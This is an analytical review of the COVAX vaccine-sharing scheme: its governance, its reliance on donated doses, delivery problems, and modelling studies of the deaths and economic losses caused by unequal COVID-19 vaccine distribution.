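The heads of Gavi and CEPI developed the idea with a small group of colleagues and backers. Gavi held a call to begin designing the AMC three weeks before its launch in June 2020. According to Médecins Sans Frontières, which cites emails between Gavi and the participants, the call included Gavi, CEPI, WHO, UNICEF, the World Bank, the Pan American Health Organization, the Gates Foundation, the consultancy McKinsey, a financial advisory firm and several academics. Nobody represented the AMC countries, and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention was also absent.

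Gavi's staff told Cooper and colleagues that they had deliberately skipped wider consultation to save time. Some poorer countries had seats on Gavi's board, but so did donors and the pharmaceutical industry, which had more influence on the terms. Later in 2020 the AMC countries got their own forum, the AMC Engagement Group, but its calls drew up to 400 people and allowed little real discussion. COVAX's partners created 18 new committees and other bodies and adapted at least nine more, with over 550 members between them. Many members still could not tell who made which decision. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* also found that COVAX was not transparent enough and that its partners did not hold one another to account.

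Governments that expected to depend on COVAX had more reason than its donors to ask what would happen if India stopped exports. They might also have objected to spending so much effort on recruiting rich members. A seat for Nigeria or Ethiopia would not by itself have produced any vaccine in early 2021, but excluding such governments certainly reduced trust in COVAX. Nunes and colleagues link this exclusion to the creation of the African Union's own purchasing body, the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust, which agreed in March 2021 to buy 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson.

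Because Gavi depended on donors and manufacturers, for most of 2021 it avoided publicly criticizing particular governments or companies for hoarding or late deliveries. Its staff argued that confidentiality agreements limited what they could say and that criticism would not have swayed governments under pressure from their own voters. Cooper and colleagues consider the silence a missed opportunity, especially with drug companies, which care about their reputations. The silence also left countries waiting for vaccines without a full explanation of the delays.

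### Whether a better scheme was possible

*COVAX and the many meanings of sharing* (Storeng, Stein and de Bengy Puyvallée, 2021) traces these weaknesses to the kind of organization COVAX was. COVAX offered to share the risks of vaccine development, the doses and the cost of the scheme, but not decision-making power or the knowledge needed to make vaccines. Public money took on part of the companies' risk, while the companies kept the profits and could keep their contracts and prices secret. Rich members could choose among COVAX's vaccines and buy more elsewhere, while the poorest depended on aid.

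The promised sharing of risk was also less useful than it looked. Storeng and colleagues point out that the Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson vaccines, among the first that WHO approved, were not in CEPI's research portfolio. Moderna's and AstraZeneca's were, but they went at first mostly to buyers outside COVAX, so CEPI's backing did not give COVAX priority access to them.

Storeng and colleagues add that COVAX made other policies harder to pursue by presenting itself as the only global solution. They quote the EU's ambassador to the African Union, who said, "Europe supports COVAX, not the TRIPS waiver", referring to the proposed suspension of patent rules. The quote shows that opponents of the waiver could cite COVAX as an alternative, but they also had commercial reasons to oppose the waiver and might have done so even without COVAX.

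Gavi defends COVAX in its white paper as a huge step forward, arguing that there was no precedent for a unified response to a pandemic and "no alternative global models" in this one. Several of Nunes and colleagues' interviewees, including one from WHO and one from COVAX, said that the concessions to rich countries were politically necessary because those countries would have rejected the original terms. Others, including an interviewee from Chatham House, thought that the people in charge had never been ready to try for more.

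The defence is persuasive on the larger demands. In mid-2020 no institution could have made the United States pool its vaccine or forced Pfizer to hand over its technology, and a scheme that waited for either would have delivered nothing. The defence is less persuasive on the concessions COVAX made. Gavi loosened its terms to attract rich buyers, but the largest still stayed away. Payments from those that joined arrived before most donor money and funded much of the first Pfizer contract, and their fees covered most of the Facility's running costs. But Cooper and colleagues conclude that the added complexity and the distraction from COVAX's main purpose outweighed these benefits. They recommend that any successor concentrate on the countries least able to buy for themselves.

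Gavi could have set up such a scheme in 2020, since it already bought vaccines for most of those countries. The scheme would have been smaller and easier to run, and Gavi's staff could have spent the summer looking for a second and third manufacturer. But it might have raised less money. Several people told Cooper and colleagues that donors were attracted partly by the idea of a scheme for the whole world.

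## What COVAX delivered, and the problems with donated doses

In January 2021 COVAX expected to have about 2.3 billion doses to deliver that year, slightly more than its target of 2 billion. It cut the forecast to 1.9 billion in June and to 1.4 billion in September. By the end of December it had delivered 957 million, about a third less than the September forecast. COVAX also sent countries provisional estimates of their shares. It warned that these were not binding, but Cooper and colleagues report that the estimates raised expectations and that people later judged COVAX by them.

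Most of the shortfall was in deliveries to richer, self-financing participants. In 2021 they received about 110 million of a planned 950 million doses, and many of them had bought vaccine elsewhere by then. The AMC countries received 833 million of the 950 million doses planned for them, or 88 per cent.

That percentage doesn't reflect when the doses arrived. Deliveries to AMC countries were small and sporadic for the first six months, and most of their doses came in the last quarter. Cooper and colleagues think that early and mid-2021 was the best time to vaccinate people at high risk in poorer countries, because political will and public demand were strongest then.

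The humanitarian buffer for refugees and others did worst. Cooper and colleagues count 3.2 million doses by the end of 2021. The final independent evaluation of the scheme, RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), counts fewer than 2.5 million by the end of 2023, for displaced people in Iran and Uganda. The two counts cannot both be right, but each is a small fraction of the 50 million doses that both evaluations give as the 2021 target.

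### COVAX's share of the world's vaccine

COVAX had shipped 1.98 billion doses by the time it closed. RTI International puts COVAX's share of the world total at about 8 per cent in one place and almost 13 per cent in another. The 8 per cent figure cannot be right, because it would mean that countries had received more than 22 billion doses, when they had administered only 13.7 billion by the end of 2023. The 13 per cent figure implies a total of about 15 billion, which leaves a plausible margin for unused doses.

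The world average says little about any particular country, because dependence on COVAX varied so much with income.

| Countries | COVAX's share of doses received in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Low-income AMC countries | 79% |
| Lower-middle-income AMC countries, excluding India | 38% |
| Upper-middle-income AMC countries | 37% |
| Upper-middle-income self-financing participants | 2% |
| High-income self-financing participants | 1.3% |

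COVAX was therefore the main supplier to the poorest countries and almost irrelevant to the richest. But the 79 per cent figure also reflects how little vaccine low-income countries could get elsewhere. By the end of 2023 they had received 0.45 doses per person from COVAX and only 0.15 from all other sources. Lower-middle-income AMC countries received more per person from COVAX, 0.63 doses, though it supplied a smaller share of their total.

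Some of the other doses came through vaccine diplomacy, in which a government supplies vaccine directly to countries whose goodwill it wants. China sold more doses than it gave away. Russia promoted Sputnik V widely, but the vaccine lacked WHO approval, and some buyers waited months for second doses. India gave away many of its early shipments until it halted exports. Cooper and colleagues found that lower-middle-income countries obtained vaccine from sources outside COVAX before its own deliveries picked up. In Senegal, for example, COVAX's doses came late, so it was doses from other sources that protected the people at highest risk. But the supplying government chose who received the vaccine and had no obligation to start with the countries in greatest need.

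In *COVAX and equitable access to COVID-19 vaccines*, Yoo, Mehta and colleagues (2022) measured whether COVAX itself favoured poorer countries. They used data on 148 countries and territories from 23 January 2022, when COVAX had allocated 1.68 billion doses and delivered 1.03 billion of them (61 per cent). They valued a dose at $7 for AMC countries and $10.55 for self-financing participants, subtracted what each country had paid, and ranked the countries by GDP per person.

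They used this to calculate a concentration index, which is twice the covariance between each country's benefit per person and its income rank, divided by the average benefit. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that benefits go disproportionately to poorer countries. If three countries of equal population received $3, $2 and $1 a person, from poorest to richest, the index would be about −0.22. If all three received $2, it would be zero.

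Yoo and colleagues found that COVAX's subsidies favoured poorer countries, and more strongly after adjusting for the number of people aged 65 and over. The method partly guarantees this result. It subtracts countries' own payments, which leaves self-financing participants with no benefit, so any subsidy to the AMC countries will appear to favour the poor.

Low-income countries received relatively few doses for their populations, and had one of the widest gaps between the doses COVAX had allocated and those it had delivered. Chad, with 16 million people, had received 1.3 million of the 3.9 million doses allocated to it, and Comoros 12,000 of its 250,000. Canada had received all of its 972,000 doses and Britain all of its 539,000, although both had far more vaccine from their own contracts. Yoo and colleagues conclude that COVAX helped to balance the distribution of vaccine but could not reverse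 the inequality in total supply.

### Why COVAX turned to donations

Gavi had traditionally discouraged donations of vaccine, and COVAX's original design did not provide for them. In late 2020, as rich governments realized they would have more vaccine than they needed, some asked Gavi whether they could donate or resell the surplus. Gavi's staff published a set of principles for donations that December but did little else to prepare. They hurried to build a system for accepting donations only after India halted exports, and France and then the G7 promised doses.

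The largest source was an agreement between the US government and Pfizer. In June 2021 it covered 500 million doses, which Pfizer would make specifically for COVAX, and in September the US government doubled that number. The United States bought some of these doses and donated them, while COVAX paid for others under the terms the US government had negotiated. These doses were more useful than most donations because they were newly made and arrived on a fairly predictable schedule.

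Donations made up nearly 60 per cent of COVAX's deliveries in 2021. Governments donated nearly 800 million doses worldwide that year, and COVAX handled 70 per cent of them, or about 550 million. RTI International's estimate that donations were more than half of deliveries is therefore more accurate than Cooper and colleagues' estimate of about half. Over the life of the scheme, 926 million doses were donations, or 47 per cent of the total.

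Cooper and colleagues call donations "on balance, a great boon". This is fair for 2021, when COVAX would have delivered only about 400 million doses without them. But donations could not give poorer countries what the scheme's founders had wanted for them, a claim on vaccines that did not depend on what richer countries could spare.

### Expiry dates, earmarks and syringes

A donation required an agreement between Gavi, the donor government and the manufacturer, which had to settle liability among other matters. The receiving country also had to indemnify the manufacturer against claims for harm, approve the vaccine for use and show that it could store the doses. COVAX set up a fund to compensate people in AMC countries who suffered serious side effects, so that they would not have to sue, but the paperwork still took time. When a donor was giving away doses that already existed, the negotiations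 used up part of their shelf life.

COVAX had intended to give countries three months' notice of each delivery but could not, because neither donors nor manufacturers could say reliably when doses would be available. Staff often had to allocate small quantities at short notice. In 2021 they ran 14 allocation rounds, each in a different way, and made 13 separate adjustments, with further procedures for donations.

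Some countries refused doses that were about to expire, and others accepted doses that expired before anyone used them. Short expiry dates also made access less equal within countries, even when no doses were wasted. A health ministry official in Côte d'Ivoire told RTI International that vaccine sometimes arrived only a month before its expiry date. The pressure to use the country's first batch in time led to an intensive publicity campaign, which at first concentrated on cities. In Indonesia, officials sent vaccine that was close to expiry mainly to areas near Jakarta, where it entered the country, so remote areas got less.

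In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, poor roads made it almost impossible to move vaccine again once it had reached a province. Officials sometimes sent a small quantity and waited to see whether people wanted it before sending more. This was a sensible way to avoid waste, but it took too long for doses that were close to expiry.

Donors could also earmark doses for particular countries or regions, which in effect made those doses bilateral gifts, with COVAX handling the transport and paperwork. COVAX's staff had no clear rule for whether to reduce a country's other deliveries to offset an earmarked donation. Reducing them kept to the allocation formula but cancelled out the donor's choice, while leaving them unchanged could let the donor's preferences distort the allocation.

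Syringes were another problem. A dose of Pfizer's vaccine was 0.3 millilitres rather than the more usual 0.5, so it needed special syringes, which were scarce. A country could have the vaccine but no proper way to inject it. This problem continued after the vaccine shortage ended. From August 2022, countries could request doses at any time instead of waiting for an allocation round. This was simpler for them, but RTI International found that the change made it harder to have the right syringes ready.

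### From shortage to surplus

By the start of 2022 COVAX had secured access to up to 4 billion doses of ten vaccines, almost 3 billion of them available by the middle of the year. Countries wanted far fewer, but COVAX continued to accept donations in 2022 and 2023. According to RTI International, it did so to keep donors' goodwill, to stop vaccine from going to waste, and to obtain the messenger RNA vaccines that many countries preferred.

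Because COVAX accepted donations, it needed even less of the vaccine it had agreed to buy. More than half of its secured supply consisted of options, which it could decline at no great cost. It also persuaded manufacturers to reduce its firm orders from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion. Even so, 9 per cent of the doses in its system went unused before they reached any country.

Ordering too much was a reasonable precaution for COVAX, as it had been for rich governments. But rich governments could pass their surplus to COVAX, which then had to go back on its own orders. Several people told RTI International that manufacturers might take a joint buyer less seriously in the next pandemic as a result. If they do, it will hurt the countries that depend on such a buyer.

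### Funding, cold storage and demand

By the end of 2021 COVAX had supplied enough vaccine to give a first dose to 22 per cent of people in low-income countries, but only 9 per cent had received one. Part of this gap was delay, since many doses had arrived in the last few weeks of the year. The rest had to do with money, equipment and demand.

Vaccination campaigns need transport, refrigerators and people to give the injections. Gavi had expected others to pay for most of this, especially the World Bank. The Bank had a $12 billion programme for buying and delivering vaccine, which it later raised to $20 billion. But more of this money went to buying vaccine than Gavi had expected, and the Bank's loans required government approvals that took time. In June 2021 Gavi approved $775 million of its own for delivery. Some of the first grants went out within days, but later ones required a longer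 application, and countries had spent little of the money by the end of the year.

An official in Cameroon's health ministry told RTI International that payments sometimes took more than four months. Indonesia stopped applying after the first round because applications took so much work and the money went to international agencies and other partners rather than to its health ministry. Gavi eventually raised about $1.6 billion for delivery in the AMC countries, which several people involved considered more than enough. Cooper and colleagues say that the shortage of vaccines to deliver in 2021 limited the damage from the delays.

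The cold-storage equipment also had to change. In late 2020 Gavi did not expect messenger RNA vaccines to make up much of COVAX's supply, so it paid for more than 5,900 ordinary refrigerators, freezers and cold rooms. Pfizer's vaccine then became COVAX's largest source of supply, and it needed storage at around −70°C. UNICEF delivered about 800 ultra-cold freezers, with room for up to 200 million doses, to 70 countries. The new freezers were critical to a rapid vaccination campaign in Vietnam between August and December 2021.

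Low demand was harder to fix. In Senegal, most of COVAX's doses arrived after public interest had fallen. Many people there feared that the campaign was a foreign plot to reduce African populations, or that COVAX was sending inferior vaccines. Most countries had also designed their immunization programmes for children, and adults were not used to visiting clinics for vaccines. By the end of 2023, low-income countries had fully vaccinated 66 per cent of their health workers but only 39 per cent of older adults, compared with 95 per cent of older adults in high-income countries.

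Weak demand was linked to the earlier shortage and does not excuse it. People wanted vaccine most when the danger seemed greatest, and by the time doses were plentiful, many no longer felt at risk. A dose that arrived in 2022 was therefore a poor substitute for one promised in early 2021, even though both count equally in COVAX's total.

Intensive help could still raise vaccination rates. In January 2022 WHO, UNICEF and Gavi began a joint effort in 34 countries where no more than a tenth of people had been vaccinated. By May 2023 the share of people fully vaccinated in those countries had risen from 3 to 28 per cent, while the world average had risen from 47 to 66 per cent. Coverage in Somalia rose from 5 to 41 per cent over the same period. Health workers there relied mainly on a single-dose vaccine, flew supplies to regions that were unsafe to reach by road, and negotiated brief access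 to areas controlled by the militant group al-Shabaab. Extra money and staff did less in Cameroon, which used COVAX funds to increase its vaccination teams from 1,900 to 6,000, but where only about 12 per cent of people completed the course.

These campaigns also competed with other health work. In Côte d'Ivoire, staff received daily allowances for COVID-19 vaccination but not for routine immunization. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of children there who received a measles vaccine fell from 71 to 62 per cent. People the evaluators interviewed thought the allowances might have contributed, though the pandemic disrupted routine care in many other ways.

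### What the 2025 evaluation can establish

RTI International reports that full vaccination in the AMC countries rose from 28 per cent in January 2022 to 52 per cent in November. This is the most encouraging figure in the evaluation, but it does not measure the effect of COVAX alone. It must include India, because the other AMC countries had reached only 49 per cent by the end of 2023, and India got most of its vaccine outside COVAX.

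The evaluators could not observe what would have happened without COVAX and, according to the annexes Gavi published with the evaluation, had no natural comparison group. They therefore used a "theory-based" design. They set out how each of COVAX's activities should have led to its intended results, then looked for evidence that each step had happened and that the assumptions behind it were sound. This design can show where a plan broke down, but it cannot reliably estimate how many of the vaccinations in 2022 were due to COVAX. The evaluators also dropped a planned modelling study of the scheme's impact and relied on other researchers' estimates of the lives it saved.

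Another weakness of the evaluation is that it relied heavily on people from COVAX itself. The four agencies that ran COVAX commissioned it, and 30 of the 31 people interviewed about the Facility's last two years came from those agencies. A separate survey went to 826 people. Of the 133 who replied, 77 were COVAX's own representatives in individual countries, so it is less impressive that two-thirds of respondents said COVAX's money had made a major or essential contribution to vaccinating target groups. The studies of six countries, with 10 to 15 interviews planned in each, are better evidence, and much of the criticism of late money and short expiry dates comes from them.

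RTI International is also clearly wrong to date the first vaccination in a low-income country to February 2022. Cooper and colleagues report that Togo, a low-income country, had fully vaccinated 93 per cent of its health workers by the end of May 2021.

RTI International calls COVAX highly successful in distributing vaccine but finds that it did not achieve its original aim of equitable access. By the end of 2023, only 36 per cent of people in low-income countries had received a first dose. For the next pandemic, RTI recommends a scheme that concentrates on those countries, has money for delivery from the start and plans for donations in advance. Better planning could solve the problems with syringes, paperwork and short notice, but it would not make donations arrive much sooner, because governments mostly gave vaccine away after they had secured enough for themselves.

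## What unequal distribution cost in lives and money

Death certificates don't record whether a vaccine came too late, so researchers use models to estimate how many deaths unequal distribution caused. They simulate the pandemic as it happened, simulate it again with vaccines distributed differently, and compare the results. Estimates of avoidable deaths range from about 157,000 to more than 8 million, mostly because researchers compared what happened with very different alternatives.

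### A forecast made before the vaccines

In September 2020, Northeastern University's *If rich countries monopolize COVID-19 vaccines* announced the results of a model commissioned by the Gates Foundation. The model, which Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues describe in *Estimating the effect of cooperative versus uncooperative strategies of COVID-19 vaccine allocation*, compared two ways of distributing 3 billion doses. In one, about 50 high-income countries took the first 2 billion and the whole world shared the rest. In the other, every country received doses in proportion to its population.

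Because nobody could predict the course of the pandemic, one simulation reran its first months as if a single-dose vaccine had been available on 16 March 2020. If the vaccine were 80 per cent effective, sharing doses in proportion to population would have averted 61 per cent of deaths up to 1 September, while serving rich countries first would have averted 33 per cent. If it were 65 per cent effective, the figures would have been 57 and 30 per cent.

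The university's headline, that monopoly could cause "twice as many deaths", was a slight exaggeration. Sharing nearly doubled the number of deaths averted, but the deaths that remained were 67 per cent of the original total under monopoly and 39 per cent under sharing, a ratio of about 1.7.

The rich-countries-first scenario is also more extreme than it looks, because high-income countries receive 2 billion doses of a single-dose vaccine but have only about 1.2 billion people. Many of those doses would presumably have protected nobody. Alessandro Vespignani, who led the team, called the model "only the first step" and noted that it did not account for whether countries could deliver the doses they received. The model is better evidence that sharing would save lives than of how many lives it would save.

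### The missed COVAX target

In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated how many more people would have survived if every AMC country had fully vaccinated 20 per cent of its eligible population by 8 December 2021, a year after the first vaccination outside a trial. They fitted a model of transmission to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then changed the amount of vaccine in the model.

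Many countries register only a fraction of deaths, so the main estimates use excess mortality, the number of deaths above what is expected in a normal year. On this basis, vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths worldwide in its first year. It would have prevented another 156,900 if the 41 countries that missed the COVAX target had met it, or another 599,300 if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its population.

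Low-income countries account for 81,750 of the deaths from the missed COVAX target. Watson and colleagues describe this as an additional 45 per cent of deaths averted, meaning 45 per cent of the 180,300 deaths that vaccines did prevent in those countries. That number was small because the countries had so little vaccine. They had about 1.09 million excess deaths since the start of the pandemic, so meeting the target would have reduced those deaths by about 7.5 per cent.

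These figures probably understate the harm from COVAX's shortfall. Watson and colleagues simulated a country meeting the target by multiplying its actual vaccinations by the same factor throughout the year. If most of its doses had come in November, most of the simulated extra doses did too, too late to do much good. COVAX's founders had wanted to protect people at high risk much earlier.

The death counts are another source of uncertainty. When Watson and colleagues used officially reported deaths instead, their estimate of the deaths that vaccines prevented in low-income countries fell from 180,300 to 20,380. They also assumed that people in every scenario would have behaved as they actually did, although a government with less vaccine might have kept restrictions longer. Gavi helped fund the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

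Gavi bases its claim about lives saved on separate modelling that the COVAX Facility commissioned from Imperial College London. The modellers estimated that vaccination averted 6.5 million deaths in AMC countries by late 2021. They credited COVAX, which had supplied 24 per cent of the doses, with averting 857,000 of these deaths, or 13 per cent. By the end of 2022, the estimated number of deaths averted by COVAX had passed 2.7 million.

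An estimate like this credits each supplier with the deaths its doses prevented. It does not show how many people would have died without COVAX, since some countries would have found vaccine elsewhere. This matters less for the poorest countries, which had few alternatives. The estimate also leaves out what Gavi calls "indirect impacts" in India, where vaccination averted an estimated 3.6 million deaths in 2021. Over 80 per cent of the doses there were the Serum Institute's version of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which Gavi's advance payment had helped the company produce. But other AMC countries were waiting for some of those doses, so they lost some of the protection that India gained.

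### A model of wider sharing, step by step

*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of 152 countries to estimate what would have happened if countries had pooled the vaccine that existed in 2021.

*Transmission.* The model groups each country's people by age and by whether they are susceptible to the virus, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered. New infections depend on how many people are infectious, how often age groups mix, how transmissible the current variant is, and a "control factor" that represents restrictions and personal caution. Moore and colleagues adjusted the control factor and death rate for each country until the model matched estimates of its real infections and deaths. Infected people do not travel between countries in this model. Countries affect each other only through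 the vaccine supply they share and the variants they all face, which become more transmissible as cumulative infections worldwide rise.

The total vaccine supply is fixed at the amount the world actually administered. In the "full sharing" scenario, all of it goes into a pool from the start of 2021, and countries draw from it in proportion to the number of people they still have to vaccinate. Every country vaccinates its oldest people first.

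In one version, each country keeps the restrictions it actually had, even if infections rise. In the other, countries that give up vaccine ease their restrictions more slowly in response to rising infections.

With behaviour unchanged, full vaccine sharing would have prevented 1.3 million deaths, about 13 per cent of the world total. Deaths would have fallen by 39 per cent in low-income countries and 25 per cent in lower-middle-income countries, but risen by about 22 per cent in high-income ones. Deaths in high-income countries would have risen less than infections, which would have gone up by 43 per cent, because these countries would still have vaccinated most of their old people before the extra infections came.

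The estimated benefit of sharing vaccines depends heavily on the assumption about behaviour. The world's actual toll was 133 deaths per 100,000 people. Full sharing would have lowered it to about 115 if behaviour had been the same, and to 84 if countries had also eased restrictions more slowly, saving nearly three times as many lives.

A simplified example shows why restrictions matter. Someone infected with the Delta variant, which spread worldwide in 2021, would infect about six others if nobody were immune or careful. Suppose that restrictions halve people's contacts and that 60 per cent of people are immune. Each case then leads to 6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 new ones, and the epidemic grows slowly. If the country gives vaccine away and only 40 per cent are immune, each case leads to 1.8 new ones, and infections rise fast. To get back to 1.2, the country has to cut contacts to a third of their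 normal level. A country that donates vaccine therefore faces either more infections or longer restrictions.

The benefit to the world is large because fewer infections delay new variants. In the model, Delta does not appear until about 35 per cent of the world's people have been infected. This is the least secure part of the model, because Moore and colleagues could observe only one pandemic, and the fact that infections and transmissibility both rose during it does not prove that the number of infections determines when a variant appears. They also call the size of any change in behaviour "highly speculative". But when countries in the model reacted half as strongly, sharing still cut infections by 33 per cent, compared with 40 per cent with a full response.

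Most of the benefit of sharing vaccines disappeared if countries waited until they had vaccinated everyone over 40, because few reached that point before the middle of 2021, and many poor countries had already had large waves of infection by then. Waiting only until people over 65 were protected preserved much more of the benefit. Moore and colleagues also modelled giving more vaccine to countries with older populations. This reduced the increase in rich countries' deaths from 22 to 16 per cent, but poor countries' deaths fell by 30 per cent instead of 39.

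The estimate of 1.3 million is a reasonable central figure for the deaths caused by distributing a fixed supply so unequally, but it depends on poor countries using their doses promptly. They had trouble with staff, freezers and demand late in 2021, which suggests that some doses would have waited in storage. But earlier deliveries would have arrived when more people wanted them.

### Why the economic estimates differ

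The two headline figures for the economic cost were forecasts of what could happen if poorer countries went without vaccines. The research institute RAND put the potential cost at $1.2 trillion a year, and a study funded by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) put it at $9.2 trillion.

*COVID-19 and the Cost of Vaccine Nationalism* (Hafner, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) describes RAND's model, in which people in countries without vaccine continue to avoid close contact. This reduces activity in hospitality, recreation, retail and wholesale, transport, and health and social care, and the losses spread to other countries through trade and investment. The model compares this with a baseline in which every country has vaccinated enough people to return gradually to normal. RAND Europe's *COVID-19 and the cost of vaccine nationalism* gives the annual loss for four scenarios, in billions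 of dollars.

| Countries with vaccine | World | EU | United States | Other high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,449 | 983 | 480 | 997 |
| United States, EU, Britain, China, India and Russia | 1,232 | 311 | 127 | 453 |
| The same, plus all other high-income countries | 292 | 76 | 30 | 73 |
| All except low-income countries | 153 | 40 | 16 | 39 |

The $1.2 trillion figure comes from the second scenario, in which Japan, Canada and South Korea have no vaccine. All three countries had plenty by the end of 2021. The last two scenarios are closer to what happened, and the losses in them are between an eighth and a quarter as large.

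The ICC figure comes from *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* (Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues, 2021), which simulates infections in 65 countries and links 35 industries in each by what they buy from one another. Vaccinated countries lose export sales, as in RAND's model, but they also lose supplies. If workers at a Brazilian steel plant fall ill, for example, American builders may run short of steel.

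ICC's *Key findings and implications of the new study* (2021) explains that the $9.2 trillion estimate assumes no vaccination in developing economies that year. If those countries vaccinated half their people, the loss would fall to $4.4 trillion. The working paper by Çakmaklı and colleagues, released the same month, gives a worst case of $6.1 trillion.

The ICC's figure is about 30 times RAND's for the most similar set of countries with vaccine. Çakmaklı and colleagues assumed that all advanced economies, China and Russia had vaccine, and the closest match in RAND's table is $292 billion. Much of the difference arises because the ICC's figure includes lost supplies in every industry as well as lost demand for a few services.

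The rest depends largely on how easily firms can adapt. In the strictest version of Çakmaklı and colleagues' model, a builder who loses steel from an unvaccinated country cannot switch to steel that manufacturers in the builder's own country import from elsewhere, and workers cannot change industries. If poorer countries lock down, the world loses $1.5 trillion when only export demand counts and $6.1 trillion with these rigid supply chains. Çakmaklı and colleagues defend the assumption as suitable for the very short run and accept that adjustment would reduce the losses later.

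Çakmaklı and colleagues have since revised their study, and their estimated loss is much smaller. In the abstract, they now estimate that world output would fall by nearly 1 per cent if rich countries vaccinated only their own people, compared with more than 7 per cent in ICC's $9.2 trillion figure. The revised estimate lies between RAND's second and third scenarios, which come to about 1.3 and 0.3 per cent, and it deserves more weight than either organisation's headline figure.

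ICC's *Study shows vaccine nationalism could cost rich countries US$4.5 trillion* (2021) also claimed a return of up to 166 times the $27.2 billion that COVAX and its sister programmes still needed. The revised study puts rich countries' return at 178 per cent, or less than three dollars back for each dollar spent. The larger claim depended on $27.2 billion removing the entire loss within the year, which was impossible in early 2021 because other buyers had already reserved most of the vaccine.

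### Whether sharing served rich countries' own interest

Ahuja and colleagues calculated that rich countries stood to gain more from buying vaccine alone than from pooling. This conflicts with Tedros's frequent argument that "no-one is safe until everyone is safe". If that were literally true, rich governments would have hoarded vaccine by mistake, and better information could have changed their minds. But the calculations left out infections that return from abroad, the main health reason for a selfish government to share.

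In *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* (2023), Han, Chen and colleagues included these infections. They divided the world into seven regions and used airline records to estimate how travellers carried the virus between them. Four of these regions made vaccine: North America, Europe and Central Asia, East Asia and the Pacific, and South Asia. In the model, each producer vaccinated only its own people until it reached a chosen level of coverage, then put a chosen share of its new doses into a pool for all regions. Han and colleagues compared the results with a "selfish" strategy, in which the producers gave nothing until they had vaccinated everyone at home.

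In simulations, sharing all vaccines from the first day cut the world's infections by about 11 per cent but raised those in Europe and Central Asia by 4.4 per cent. Sharing could benefit both producing and non-producing regions once the producers had vaccinated about 60 per cent of their people. It was likely to benefit both at about 80 per cent coverage, as it did in more than 80 per cent of simulations. In the best scenario, the producing regions avoided 16.7 million infections and 82,000 deaths, and the others avoided 4.3 million infections and 7,000 deaths.

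The gain arose because an extra dose prevented about 79 times as many infections in sub-Saharan Africa as in North America, where most people already had protection. Fewer infections abroad meant fewer infected people arriving in North America and Europe, and this far outweighed the small rise in local transmission.

This is a case for sharing, but a narrower one than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract lists the 16.7 million avoided infections under "high-income countries", while the results list them under the producing regions, which include India, Pakistan and most of East Asia. South and East Asia received more from the pool than they gave, so part of this "self-interest" is that of countries that would be net recipients of doses.

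According to Moore and colleagues, high-income countries had fully vaccinated about 75 per cent of their people at the end of 2021, so a government that waited for the 80 per cent threshold would also have shared late, keeping its vaccine through nearly the whole year, much as rich governments did. The lower threshold of 60 per cent would have justified sharing somewhat sooner, but still after the months when doses would have saved the most lives in poor countries.

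*National interest may require distributing COVID-19 vaccines to other countries* (Rotesi, Pin and colleagues, 2021) similarly found that donating vaccines could be the best choice for the United States once it had reached herd immunity, when enough people are immune that outbreaks die out.

Delta made herd immunity very hard to reach. Because each case could lead to about six others, a country had to cut transmission by five-sixths, or 83 per cent. Moore and colleagues assumed that two doses made people 75 per cent less likely to catch the virus and 45 per cent less likely to pass it on if infected. Together, these effects cut a vaccinated person's contribution to the spread by 86 per cent. A country relying on vaccines alone would therefore have had to vaccinate about 97 per cent of its population, including children, before protection began to wane. Past infections lowered that figure,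 but a government that waited for herd immunity might never have reached it.

Han and colleagues probably overstate how much a donor gains from reducing infections abroad, because they assumed that infected people travel as often as everyone else. Tests and quarantine at the border would keep some infected travellers out without any donation. Han and colleagues also treated each region as a single decision-maker. If Belgium donates doses, most of the benefit from fewer infected travellers goes to other countries, so Belgium has reason to let its neighbours donate instead. But they also left out any effect of sharing on new variants, and including it could make sharing more valuable to the donor.

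Moore and colleagues, who did include variants, conclude that distributing vaccine by need would have "beneficial effects for all", but their results support this only with qualifications. When vaccine was shared this way, rich countries as a group had more deaths unless they kept restrictions for longer, and even then some gained little. Sharing may have served their long-term interest, but a leader who extended a lockdown to send vaccine abroad would have had to explain that to voters.

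The economic case requires less sacrifice from donors, because they can give money and keep their doses. Hafner and colleagues estimated that leaving out the poorest countries would cost high-income countries, China, India and Russia a combined $119 billion a year. Vaccinating the poorest countries would cost about $25 billion, a return of $4.80 on the dollar. If only the high-income countries' losses are counted, the return is about $4. But a country that paid for everything itself might still lose money. By RAND's figures, the United States would gain only $16 billion a year, less than the $25 billion cost. Rich countries needed to share the cost, but each could hope that the others would pay.

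Self-interest therefore gave rich countries good reason to finance more vaccine for everyone and to give away their surplus promptly, but little reason to give up scarce doses in the first months of 2021, before they had protected their own vulnerable people. Anyone who wanted them to do that had to appeal to a standard of fairness, such as the one Emanuel and colleagues proposed.

### Earlier doses and more doses

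*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) examines what 20 poorer countries would have gained from more vaccine, or from the same amount sooner. In the study, the extra or earlier doses don't come from rich countries' supplies, so the results measure the harm of going without vaccine but not how much of that harm hoarding caused.

If the 20 countries had vaccinated people at the American rate, they would have avoided between 54 and 94 per cent of their Covid-19 deaths in the year to October 2021, including about 149,000 in Indonesia alone. If they had started when the United States did but with the same number of doses they actually received, they would have avoided between 6 and 50 per cent. Morocco would have gained the most from an early start, since it had a good supply and began about two months after the United States. Zambia began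 four months late, but had so few doses that starting sooner would have helped much less.

Restrictions could hardly have made up for the lack of vaccine. Nearly half of these countries would have had to cut transmission by at least 40 per cent more for four months to save as many lives as vaccinating at the American rate would have.

Vespignani, who also worked on this study, drew a different lesson than he had in 2020. He said in a Medical Xpress article (2023) that simply moving doses from rich to poor countries would mean "more deaths in the higher income countries". He wanted much greater manufacturing capacity ready for the next pandemic.

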